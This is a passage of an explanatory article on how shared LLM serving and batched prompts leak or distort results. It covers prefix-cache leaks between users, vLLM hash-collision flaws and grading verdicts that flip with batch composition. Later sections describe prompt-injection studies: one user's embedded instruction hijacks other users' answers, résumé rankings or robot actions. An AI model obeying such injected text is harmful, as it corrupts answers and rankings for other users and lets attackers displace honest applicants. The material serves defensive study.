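Giving each user a separate cache prevents this leak. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the speed advantage, because two strangers seldom send prompts that begin with the same long passage. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. Many services still share a cache within an organisation. This is usually acceptable, but it could reveal a director's confidential prompt to an employee.

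vLLM lets operators separate users with a "cache salt", a piece of text that the software includes when it labels the stored blocks. Only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's blocks. The salt is optional, so an operator has to decide to use it.

A provider's separation of its customers' caches can fail if users reach it through another company. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this with OpenRouter in November and December 2025. By default, OpenRouter sends its customers' requests to a provider under its own account, so the provider sees them as one large organisation and may let them share a cache.

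Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. None showed any sharing between accounts when contacted directly. Through OpenRouter, all three did, but to very different degrees:

- At Groq, every test request from a second user reused text that the first had sent.
- At Fireworks, response times gave strong evidence of sharing.
- At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests reused another user's text. The test prompts were long random strings, so even a few matches are unlikely to be coincidences.

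Some of these leaks could be found without measuring response times. Groq and OpenAI report in their responses how many tokens came from the cache, and at Groq the cache sharing was visible from this number even though the timing test did not detect it reliably. Delaying fast responses would therefore not have been enough to hide cache hits.

The sharing between accounts disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys. Fahey suggests that OpenRouter could also pass on customer identifiers, if providers agreed to keep a separate cache for each customer. The experiment shows that isolation failed, but not that an attacker could easily read private messages, because the prompts were about 4,000 tokens long and no one's real prompt was recovered.

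### Different prompts with the same key

A cache can also change the content of an answer if the server retrieves the wrong calculations. To find stored blocks quickly, vLLM uses a hash function to compute a number, called a key, from each block's tokens and everything before them. If two different texts get the same key (a collision), the server may use calculations from one user's prompt to answer another's.

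Earlier versions of vLLM used Python's built-in hash function to compute keys for prompts. In Python 3.12, one value used in the calculation became constant, which made the keys predictable. GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) explains that someone who knew a prompt in use could prepare a different prompt with the same key and send it first. The server might then use the attacker's text when it answered the victim. The official US vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), describes the same effect.

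Both records describe a possible attack, and neither reports an actual one. The advisory rates the severity at 2.6 out of 10. It estimates that a server with 50,000 cached messages of average length 300 would have an accidental collision about once in a trillion requests, so the flaw was unlikely to affect ordinary users unless someone exploited it.

vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2 by starting the calculation from a value that changes each time the program runs. Since version 0.11, it has used SHA-256 by default, a cryptographic hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to produce collisions. This costs very little time. In an earlier version of its documentation, vLLM put the delay at about 6 milliseconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens.

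Another collision in 2025 required no knowledge of hash functions. vLLM computed an image's key from the colours of its pixels but not its width and height. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) gives the example of two images, one 30 by 100 pixels and the other 100 by 30. They could get the same key if they contained the same sequence of pixels, as two plain white images would. Two ordinary photographs would almost never match, but an attacker could create a match by arranging one image's pixels, in the same order, into a different shape. vLLM fixed this in version 0.9.0.

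## Grading many items in one prompt

Developers choose to put many items in one prompt, usually to save money, whereas collisions and leaks in a shared server usually happen without their knowledge.

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much social scientists can save by labeling many texts in one prompt. Labeling 100,000 texts on four questions takes 400,000 calls with one text and one question per prompt, but only 4,000 with 25 texts and all four questions per prompt. For tweets and a mid-priced model, the paper estimates that this cuts the bill from about $337 to under $50.

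### How often a new grouping changes the verdict

The student's answer about the range of tolerance, which a model graded differently in different company, comes from an experiment by Xie and Alanwar with three tasks and 2,000 items in each:

- Harm: social-media comments, rated on a five-level scale. The decision is whether a comment reaches the level for insults or harassment aimed at a person.
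- Grading: short science answers, rated incorrect, partly correct or correct. The decision is whether the answer is correct.
- Stars: reviews of local businesses, for which the model estimates the customer's rating. The decision is whether it is four stars or more.

Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in batches of 25, using three random groupings. For comparison, Xie and Alanwar counted how many decisions changed after two trivial edits (new labels for the items and a reworded instruction). Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, later repeated the harm and grading tasks.

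| Decisions changed by | Harm and grading, 4–9 billion parameters | Harm and grading, 14–32 billion | Stars, 4–9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new random grouping | 11–22% | 6–15% | 2.9–3.9% |
| The more disruptive trivial edit | 4.2–8.4% | 1.8–5.5% | 1.3–2.2% |
| Difference, in points | 6.5–13.3 | 4.2–9.1 | 1.4–2.0 |

Rounding differences in the server batch changed only 0.5–2.1% of harm and grading decisions for the five smaller models, so they explain little of the effect. Comparing only two groupings misses some items whose verdicts can change. Across six batches, between 24% and 50% of the harm and grading items did not get the same verdict every time.

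Star ratings were much more stable because the task is easy. Regrouping the reviews changed the written rating of 16–21% of them, but usually to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the threshold. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar had set a minimum difference that would count as a general effect. The difference for star ratings was smaller than this minimum, so Xie and Alanwar limit their claim to judgements with real ambiguity.

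On the harm and grading tasks, a model's confidence only partly predicts which verdicts will stay the same when items are grouped differently. A new grouping changed 14–38% of decisions on items the model was unsure about when it judged them alone, and 6–21% of decisions on items it was sure about.

Smaller batches did not help much either. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of harm and grading decisions differed from those the model made when it saw the same items alone, compared with 12–23% with fifty. Telling the model to treat the items separately was also not enough. The grading prompt included the words that each answer "is graded on its own", yet grading had the highest flip rate of all, 22% for the model Granite.

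It is unclear how far larger models would reduce the problem. Within the Qwen3 family, renaming the labels changed 24.2% of single-item harm decisions at 1.7 billion parameters and only 1.1% at 8 billion. Grading items in batches instead of one at a time changed 24.0% of decisions at 1.7 billion and 12.8% at 8 billion, with no further improvement at 32 billion.

### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

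If x stands for all the texts in the prompt and y_t for the verdict in slot *t*, the probability of the model's whole list of verdicts is the product over all slots of

p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Other cases can therefore affect a verdict through two channels, their texts (part of x) and the verdicts already written (y_1 to y_{t−1}).

To separate the channels, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a target item. They replaced part of the earlier text, leaving the target's own text unchanged, and recalculated the probabilities of the possible verdicts. The table gives the share of target decisions that changed on the harm and grading tasks, across the five smaller models.

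| Replacement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from a batch with other neighbours | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from that other batch | 9–26% |
| Both from the other batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts in shuffled order | 5–19% |
| The verdicts the model gives the same neighbours alone | 2–12% |

The texts and the verdicts have effects of similar strength on the model's decisions. Replacing both together changed fewer decisions than the two separate replacements combined, and often fewer than replacing either one alone. A likely reason is that replacing only one leaves the model with verdicts that don't match the texts, and this mismatch itself affects the next verdict.

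When Xie and Alanwar kept an item in its slot and reordered its neighbours, 4.0% of decisions changed in the first slot and 9.9–11.8% in the later slots they checked. The model has written no verdicts when it judges the first item, so the lower rate there is further evidence for the verdict channel.

Neighbouring texts can also affect a model's decisions without any earlier verdicts in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar first noticed the problem in a moderation system for Chinese video comments. The system's closed model received 16 comments per request but answered for each one separately. Batching changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions on two test collections, while running the same batches twice changed 1.7% and 1.5%. None of these comments was written to influence the model, but a user who can write one of the texts could try to do so deliberately.

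### Why an accuracy test misses the changes

A developer who checks a batched grader against human labels may find nothing wrong. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, which for the harm task is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one (a tie counts as half). Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect rater scores 1. For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on the harm and grading tasks. For the four larger models, it raised AUROC on the harm task by 0.011 to 0.057.

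The explanation is simple arithmetic. Let A and B be two groupings of the same items, and let the decision be yes or no. If A and B give an item different decisions, exactly one of them must be wrong. If they give it the same decision, both are right or both are wrong. The items that change are therefore those with an error in only one grouping. With e_A and e_B as the two error rates and e_AB as the share of items on which both are wrong, the flip rate is

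F = (e_A − e_AB) + (e_B − e_AB) = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

For example, suppose that each grouping produces 250 errors in 1,000 comments and that 180 of those errors appear in both. Accuracy is 75% both times, but 70 comments went from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right, so 14% of the decisions changed. That share could range from zero, if the groupings had all their errors in common, to half, if they had none in common. Accuracy depends only on e_A and e_B, whereas the flip rate also depends on how many errors overlap.

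This affects how to read the strongest case for batching, a study by Pipal and colleagues. They tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets with expert labels, in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the eight models, batches of up to 100 reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points and token costs by over 80%. Some models even identified a tweet's topic more accurately in large batches, perhaps because the other tweets helped them distinguish the categories. Pipal and colleagues conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models, and that the resulting error is smaller than the disagreement between their human coders (6–21%).

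In that last comparison, disagreement between coders counts every tweet that two people labelled differently, but the fall in accuracy is a net figure, new errors minus corrected ones. Two runs with identical accuracy could therefore disagree with each other as often as the coders did. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so they did not measure how many labels would change if the tweets were regrouped into batches of the same size.

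Their advice is still reasonable for a researcher who wants to know how common a topic is in 100,000 tweets, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel in the total. The researcher should check that they do, because in Xie and Alanwar's experiment the share of comments that Gemma-4 flagged as harmful fell from 49% to 31% with batching, even though its AUROC rose slightly.

A test on scientific literature shows how a score can improve while decisions get worse. Systematic reviewers first screen hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies might be relevant. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested LLMs on this step for five software-engineering reviews, with either one study or 20 per prompt. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0%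 of GPT-5-mini's.

In one of the reviews, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46. F2 combines the share of relevant studies the model finds with the share of its selections that are relevant, and gives more weight to the first. With batching, Llama included 101 studies it had previously excluded, of which 29 were relevant, and excluded 13 relevant studies it had previously included. In total, 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse.

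Hida and colleagues grouped the studies in only one way and ran each condition once, so wording or random variation could have caused some of the changes. These factors probably explain little of the change in Llama's decisions, because adding a sentence about the share of relevant studies to the batched prompts changed none of its 6,642 decisions. The same sentence changed 0.9–9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, so batching may account for only part of the changes in that model.

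In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the studies were relevant, batching raised the share Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the only balanced review, where 53% of the studies were relevant, batching lowered the share by 25.3 points. Batching may push Llama towards including a moderate number of studies from each batch, as if there were a quota, but one balanced review is too little evidence to establish this.

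### Small shifts in score, many changed decisions

Xie and Alanwar also explain why a modest influence on a model's judgement can change so many decisions. In their simplified account, the model gives each item a score on a continuous scale, and the decision is yes if the score is above a threshold. The surroundings of the item shift the score a little. Let D be the share of all variation in scores that comes from the surroundings, with the rest coming from differences between the items. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, two independent groupings give an item different decisions with probability

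arccos(1 − D)/π ≈ √(2D)/π.

The surroundings change 4.5% of decisions if they contribute 1% of the variance, and 14.4% if they contribute 10%. Ten times the variance therefore causes only about three times as many changes.

The square root appears because only items near the threshold can flip. Scores typically shift by one standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, and the number of items within that distance of the threshold is roughly proportional to the distance. The loss of AUROC, however, is roughly proportional to D itself, so when D is small, a grader can change a noticeable share of its decisions while losing almost no accuracy. On harm and grading, D was between 0.06 and 0.24 for the five smaller models. On star ratings it was below 0.01.

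The same framework shows which feature of the surroundings matters. Take Qwen3-8B on the harm task:

- A completely new grouping changed 14.9% of decisions.
- Shuffling the same 25 comments changed 12.8%. The remaining 2.1 points come from membership, that is, from which other comments were in the batch.
- Giving a comment new neighbours but keeping its slot changed 13.0%. The remaining 1.9 points come from the slot.

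That leaves 10.9 points, nearly all of which comes from the order of the neighbours. The small remainder arises because a slot's effect can vary with the set of neighbours.

Order was the largest component for every model on both tasks. It accounted for 42–69% of D, and the slot accounted for 9–32%. In a later experiment with more repetitions, membership accounted for 11–22%. Membership is the smallest of the three on average, but the hardest to remove.

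### What voting can and cannot repair

One way to reduce the effect of order is to grade the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict. Xie and Alanwar did this for two groupings of the harm and grading items and counted how many verdicts still differed between the groupings. With three orders, 71–76% of the changes remained, compared with 60–69% with five and 52–60% with nine.

The square-root law is one reason for the slow progress. Averaging scores over nine independent contexts would divide the variance from the surroundings by nine, but the number of changed decisions by only about three. A majority vote does worse than an average because it counts a narrow yes the same as an emphatic one. Even if it made no difference which other items were in the prompt, the threshold model predicts that nine votes would leave 42–45% of the changes. Voting over orders can never remove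 all the changes, because the other 24 items do affect the decision and are the same in every reordering.

Voting over completely different batches averages out the effect of which items share a batch, but it leaves any systematic difference between batched and single-item judgement. Suppose that a model flags a comment in 80% of random batches but not when it judges the comment alone. A majority vote over many batches settles on the most common batched verdict, so it would flag the comment almost every time and disagree with the single-item verdict more often than one batch does. If the model flagged the comment in only 20% of batches, the vote would settle on the single-item verdict.

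A single batch's verdict differed from the single-item verdict on 16.0% of harm and grading decisions on average. The majority verdict across fifteen batches still differed on 12.6% (8.4% to 17.8%, depending on the model and task). Part of this difference was a change in overall strictness, but when Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold so that batches gave as many positive decisions as single-item grading, the majority verdict still differed on 7.9–13.5%.

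Among items where the single-item verdict differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority verdict agreed with the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

### Items judged one after another in a conversation

Some developers send items one at a time in the same conversation, so the model sees the earlier items and answers when it judges each new one. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how much this history affects the verdicts of 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to say whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 items with no history and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions. The earlier answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

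The average effect was small, about five percentage points (d = −0.17, where d is the mean change divided by its standard deviation). It was stronger for items on which a model had given mixed answers without any history (d = −0.36) than for items on which it had always given the same answer (d = −0.15). The most common answer changed in 15.3% of all combinations of model, item and history. Fifty earlier questions had about the same average effect as five. One or two earlier verdicts may be enough to produce the effect, but Temkit did not test fewer than five.

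The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. Temkit interprets the negative sign as a drift towards "no". But the score measures how much more often a model gives the answer that dominated the history, so a negative score after a history of "no" should mean fewer "no" answers. In a follow-up on code with two of the models, histories of both kinds raised the probability of "yes". The size is also uncertain, because software could not classify 7% of the answers as yes or no. Depending on what those answers meant, d could be from −0.32 to −0.03.

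An earlier experiment found a contrast effect, in which good items make the next ones look worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked models to rate how well documents answered a search query. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either highly relevant or irrelevant, followed by documents of middling relevance, which were the same in both versions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the middling documents lower scores after highly relevant ones. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches and did the opposite in the longest. These models are now old, but their mixed results suggest that earlier items may not always push later scores in the same direction.

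When a model grades reports in one continuous history, a student's grade can depend on the order of the file names. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 reports from a graduate course, both separately and in one continuous history in ascending or descending order of file name. Grades with a history differed significantly from grades without one. Agreement on the students' relative standings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.374 between separate grading and ascending order, and 0.532 between the two orders. When the model graded the full set of 180 reports separately several times, agreement between runs was at least 0.67, so random variation explains some of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

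A warning in the prompt may not solve the problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed models a text together with a randomly chosen low score that an earlier version had supposedly received. The score lowered the new ratings in seven of eight models. In a test on one model and task, neither an instruction to disregard the score nor a request to reason step by step reduced the effect. The experiment shows that models have trouble ignoring a score they can see, but it doesn't measure how strongly they react to scores for other people's work, because the score was for an earlier draft of the same text.

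### People who decide in sequence

Human judges also let one case affect the next. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were somewhat more likely to say no after a yes, and yes after a no, than the merits of the cases warranted. PBS's *How gambler's fallacy affects your decision making*, which summarizes the research, describes the bias as slight.

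They favour the explanation that people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance. A judge who has just granted asylum several times in a row may feel that a refusal is due. They could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weak. The bias was stronger among less experienced decision-makers, after longer streaks, and when successive cases were similar or close together in time.

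An applicant whose case follows a run of approvals is therefore in a similar position to a pupil whose answer follows 24 others in a prompt. But longer streaks strengthened the human bias, whereas in Temkit's experiment a longer history made little difference on average. The language models also had no consistent tendency to alternate.

The human bias matters when evaluating the technology, because the alternative to a batched model may be a tired examiner with a pile of scripts. But it doesn't justify batching, because a developer can start every case with an empty history, even though an asylum judge can't forget the morning's hearings.

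### Who receives the arbitrary verdict

Errors that depend on the batch are more likely in ambiguous cases, as the tests on uncertain items show, so pupils and commenters do not all face a similar risk. These are often the cases where a careful decision matters most. Two pupils who submit the same borderline answer may get different grades because they were in different batches, and neither could know why. This conflicts with the principle of individual fairness, which holds that similar people should be treated similarly.

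Batching can also shift a burden from one group to another. Xie and Alanwar grouped a separate sample of 2,000 comments by whom they targeted, then compared how many a model flagged as harmful when it graded them one at a time and in batches. The table compares the results for comments that target a race with those for all comments.

| Model | Target a race: alone | Target a race: batched | All comments: alone | All comments: batched |
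|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 58% | 35% | 51% | 32% |
| Granite | 66% | 48% | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 64% | 57% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 70% | 65% | 64% |
| GLM-4 | 49% | 55% | 50% | 50% |

With Gemma-4, the change would mostly affect the people the comments attack, because far more of those comments would stay online. With GLM-4, more people who write about race would have a comment removed, even though the overall share of flagged comments stayed the same. Some of the extra removals might be correct, since a comment that targets a race is not necessarily harmful by the scale's standard, and vice versa. There were about 650 such comments, and Xie and Alanwar give no margins of error for the differences between groups, so small differences may be due to chance. But the fall from 58% to 35% is large enough to amount to a change in moderation policy, which a platform could make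 without noticing if it combined its requests to save money.

### One item per prompt, with a cached beginning

The reliable remedy is to put each item in its own prompt. This used to mean paying for the instructions every time, but prefix caching, which reuses the calculations for a shared beginning, has removed most of that cost. To use it, the developer puts everything that stays the same, including the question, at the start of the prompt and the item at the end.

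Let S be the number of tokens in the shared part, L the number in one item, *k* the batch size, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item as cS + L when an item is sent alone with the shared part cached, and S/k + L for a batch without a cache. For example, suppose the instructions have 2,000 tokens and each item has 100, with c = 0.1 and batches of 25.

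| Arrangement | Input cost per item, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | 2,100 |
| One item per prompt, cached beginning | 300 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | 180 |
| Batch of 25, cached beginning | 108 |
| Batch of 25 in nine orders, no cache | 1,620 |

The cached beginning cuts the input cost of separate grading by 86%. It remains more expensive than a single batch but costs less than a fifth as much as voting over nine orders, and it removes the influence of other items instead of reducing it. At c = 0.1, separate prompts are even cheaper than uncached batches of fewer than ten. (These figures leave out output tokens and the one-off cost of storing the beginning.)

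The saving depends on the service. Xie and Alanwar report that cached input costs at most a tenth of the normal price on Anthropic and newer OpenAI models, but only if the shared beginning has at least 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. Developers who run their own server can cache a beginning of any length at almost no cost per item, so grading items separately costs them about as much as grading a cached batch. Rounding differences between server batches can still affect separate prompts, but they changed far fewer decisions in this experiment.

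Developers can also keep several items in one prompt and block information from passing between them. A mask on attention, the step where a model combines information from different tokens, can restrict each item and its verdict to the shared instructions and that item's own text. Each item's label and position numbers must also stay the same wherever the item appears in the prompt. Customers of a commercial service usually can't change the attention calculation, so this option is mainly for developers who run their own models.

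Batching still makes sense when the items are clear-cut and the instructions are short, as with the star ratings. Xie and Alanwar recommend that anyone who uses it report how many decisions differ between two random groupings and how many differ from single-item grading, alongside the number that change under a trivial edit. These counts require no human labels, so a developer can compute them before anyone has checked the verdicts.

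## One participant's text that changes everyone's results

Neighbouring items can change a verdict even when nobody intends it. If an operator puts several people's material in one prompt, one of them can also deliberately change the results by writing an instruction to the model into their own text. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to process. A job applicant might use it to rank above the other candidates, and a fraudster might use it to put a link to a fake website into strangers' answers.

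### Why the model can't tell whose instruction applies

Chat software marks each part of a prompt with a role, such as "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person asking and "tool" for web pages and other outside material. The roles are meant to indicate how much authority each part has, but they don't separate one participant from another. The interfaces that Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* had a single user role, so the software had to put everyone's messages under that role and identify the senders in ordinary text. Of the 26 models they tested, even leading ones often failed to prioritise consistently when users' instructions conflicted.

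When a batch consists of questions, the model can't ignore all instructions in the items, because every question is itself a request. It has to do what each user asks, but only in the answer to that user. If one user's text sets a rule for the whole batch, that rule can look just like one from the developer.

Giving each participant a separate role might not be enough either. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise the role of a piece of text. They used identical texts with different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. In a test conversation that included the model's own reasoning, the probes gave this reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when it was marked correctly, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the whole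 conversation was marked as user text. In this test, the style of the text determined how the model represented it, and the markers made almost no difference.

### Five questions, one of them malicious

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, measured how far one user's instruction spreads through a prompt batch. Their benchmark, BatchSafeBench, uses 200 school maths problems and 200 reading questions, divided into 80 batches of five. They wrote 150 attack instructions with GPT-4o's help. Fifty are content attacks, which add material such as an advertisement or a link to every answer. The other 100 are reasoning attacks, which change the answers themselves, 50 for maths and 50 for reading. Each batch is paired with the 50 content attacks and the 50 reasoning attacks for its subject, for a total of 8,000 test cases. In each case, one randomly chosen question contains the instruction.

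The table shows the share of answers that followed the attack, averaged over both subjects and both types of attack. One answer in five was to the attacker's own question, so any rate above 20% must include other users' answers. The last two columns show the rates when the developer's prompt included an instruction to treat every question independently, and when the attacker added a sentence to counter that defence.

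| Model | Attack success | Maths accuracy: no attack → reasoning attack | Success with defence | Success with defence and counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 cases) | 96.8% | 96.0% → 15.5% | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 90.0% → 22.7% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 92.0% → 24.6% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 88.2% → 25.2% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 96.2% → 38.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
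| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 78.4% → 20.1% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 85.0% → 27.1% | 57.6% | 61.8% |

The defence worked almost perfectly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the other models still followed the attack in about half or more of their answers. Developers therefore can't rely on such an instruction until they have tested it on their own model.

More accurate models were generally easier to attack. Yue and Yao suspect this is because these models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Doubling the batch to ten questions lowered the attack's success rate by at most about five percentage points. When the added material was openly hateful, the rate fell to 10–31% for every model except DeepSeek-R1. The models could evidently reject offensive words, but in the main test none refused a batch because one user was giving orders about the others' answers.

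The attack worked best when the instruction was in the first question. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate differed by up to 27% between the beginning and the middle of the batch. Putting the instruction in the last question also worked better than putting it in the middle. An instruction in the last question can still change the first answer because the model processes all five questions before it writes anything.

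### Detecting an attacked batch

Yue and Yao also trained a probe to recognise attacked batches from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. It was right 98% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B and 94% for Qwen2.5 7B. It was right 92–93% of the time on attack instructions that were not in its training data. Yue and Yao suggest that an operator could process the questions in a suspicious batch one at a time.

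With this response, false alarms do little harm. Suppose that 100 batches in 100,000 contain an attack and the probe classifies both kinds of batch correctly 95% of the time. It catches 95 attacks, misses five, and wrongly flags 4,995 harmless batches, so the operator loses the savings from batching on about 5% of the traffic. An attacker who can try repeatedly may find wording that the probe misses, but Yue and Yao did not test this. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial services usually don't have.

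*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes a classifier that used a model's activations to distinguish commands the model was supposed to carry out from commands that were only data, with an AUROC of about 0.92. The classifier still worked when the researchers reversed the link between a command's role and its formatting, so it was not just detecting quotation marks. But a model can represent this distinction internally and still obey the wrong command.

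### Newer models

Most models in BatchSafeBench date from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 is from January 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models, so the success rates above may not apply to them. Related experiments suggest that newer models still have the problem.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, asked models to pick the most relevant of four documents. They then added an instruction to a document that the model had not picked and repeated the question. On one collection of web searches, GPT-4.1-mini and the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 models with 12 to 70 billion parameters picked the altered document 84–100% of the time when the instruction was at the end. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. The older Flan-T5 models, which have a different architecture, followed the instruction only about 3% of the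 time, but they couldn't produce a valid ranked list even without an attack.

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tested current models, including gpt-6-luna and Kimi-K3, on naming an article's topic. Their confidence scores often differed between hijacked and normal answers, but not reliably enough to block the attacks. The experiment shows that current models can still be hijacked, but because each request contained only one article, it doesn't show how far an instruction spreads to other items.

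### Ten applicants for one job

In a ranking, one applicant can push others down without mentioning them. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two models a job advertisement for an IT support specialist and a pool of ten invented résumés, and asked for a strict ranking from 1 to 10. In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, half had ten years and half had five.

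One applicant's résumé then received an extra sentence that added no qualifications. It was either praise or an explicit command about how to rank the applicant. The table shows the average number of places the applicant gained over 100 rounds.

| Applicant with the extra sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2: praise | DeepSeek-V3.2: command | GPT-4o-mini: praise | GPT-4o-mini: command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
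| Equal pool | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mixed pool, five years' experience | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The average place in the equal pool is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. With DeepSeek, one sentence of praise produced a gain almost that large.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that less experienced applicants can occasionally overtake more experienced ones, which understates the result for DeepSeek with a command. Even if the model had always put the five less experienced applicants last, their average place would have been 8, so a gain of 6.5 places means that the one with the command finished, on average, between first and second.

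### Who loses the places

Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on the other applicants, but we can calculate it. The places from 1 to 10 always add up to 55, so every place that one applicant gains is a place that somebody else loses. If *k* of *N* applicants inject and gain *g* places each on average, the honest applicants lose

kg/(N − k)

places each on average. With one injector and a gain of 4.2, each of the nine others loses a little under half a place.

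Employers usually interview only the top few applicants, so an applicant who gains a place by prompt injection lowers the others' chances. Suppose three of ten equally qualified applicants get an interview, so each has a 30% chance. If one of them secures a place by injection, the other nine compete for two places and each one's chance falls to 22%. If three do so, the honest applicants have no chance, although their own applications haven't changed.

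When more applicants injected, each injector gained less. With DeepSeek, the gains approached zero once about eight in ten applicants injected. Baxi and colleagues therefore describe screening as most vulnerable when manipulation is rare. But a small average gain for the injectors can still mean a large loss for the few honest applicants. If eight of ten inject and each gains a quarter of a place, the other two lose a full place each. Honest applicants then have a reason to inject too, to keep their position.

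Prompt injection is still rare in real résumés. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%. At that rate, if applicants act independently, about 63% of pools of 100 résumés would contain at least one. More than 90% of the injections were hidden keywords or claims about experience rather than instructions to the model, so the gains that commands produced in the experiment don't show how much these applicants benefited.

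### One shared call or one call per robot

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested whether separate model calls stop an instruction from spreading. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4o-mini controlled robots that had to put food in a fridge. Normally, one call received what all the robots could see and returned an action for each. The researchers added a false notice, meant to get a mug and an egg broken, to what one robot, Alice, could see. They then repeated the test with a separate call for each robot. Each set-up had only five runs.

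| Result with two robots, notice shown only to Alice | Shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the other robot, Bob, took a harmful action | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful actions by Alice, average per run | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Share of the two targets broken | 90% | 50% |

With the shared call, the model assigned most of the breaking to Bob. Separate calls stopped the instruction from spreading to Bob, but Alice still followed it. When both robots received the notice, Bob obeyed it in every run, even with separate calls.

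Five runs are weak evidence by themselves. If separate calls made no difference, all three affected runs would fall in the shared group 8% of the time by chance. Bob was also affected in all five earlier runs with the shared call, and including them lowers that probability to below 1%. In five runs with three robots and separate calls, the two uninjected robots also took no harmful actions. There is also a clear mechanism, because separate calls removed the notice from the observations in Bob's prompt.

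In the shared set-up, the instruction spread only from robots listed earlier in the prompt to those listed later. Nagaraja and colleagues say this happened because the model had already chosen Alice's action before it encountered Bob's notice, and they recommend listing the least trusted robots last. This explanation is doubtful because the model received every robot's observations in a single call before it wrote any action. The model may instead have tended to give extra work to the robot listed second, since Bob averaged 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4 when both received the notice. In BatchSafeBench, an attack in the last question was more effective than one in the middle, so putting untrusted text last is not a safe general rule.

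The separate calls still shared a plan and a memory, and Nagaraja and colleagues wrote a notice to exploit this. Its content reached Bob's prompt through the memory in all five runs, and Bob took a harmful action in one of them. Isolation therefore also has to cover anything the system stores and reuses, which is harder when an agent is supposed to remember things for a whole workplace.

### Separate scores for people who compete

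If each person only needs their own question answered, the operator can use one prompt per question, as Xie and Alanwar recommend for ambiguous items. A malicious user's instruction then never enters other people's prompts.

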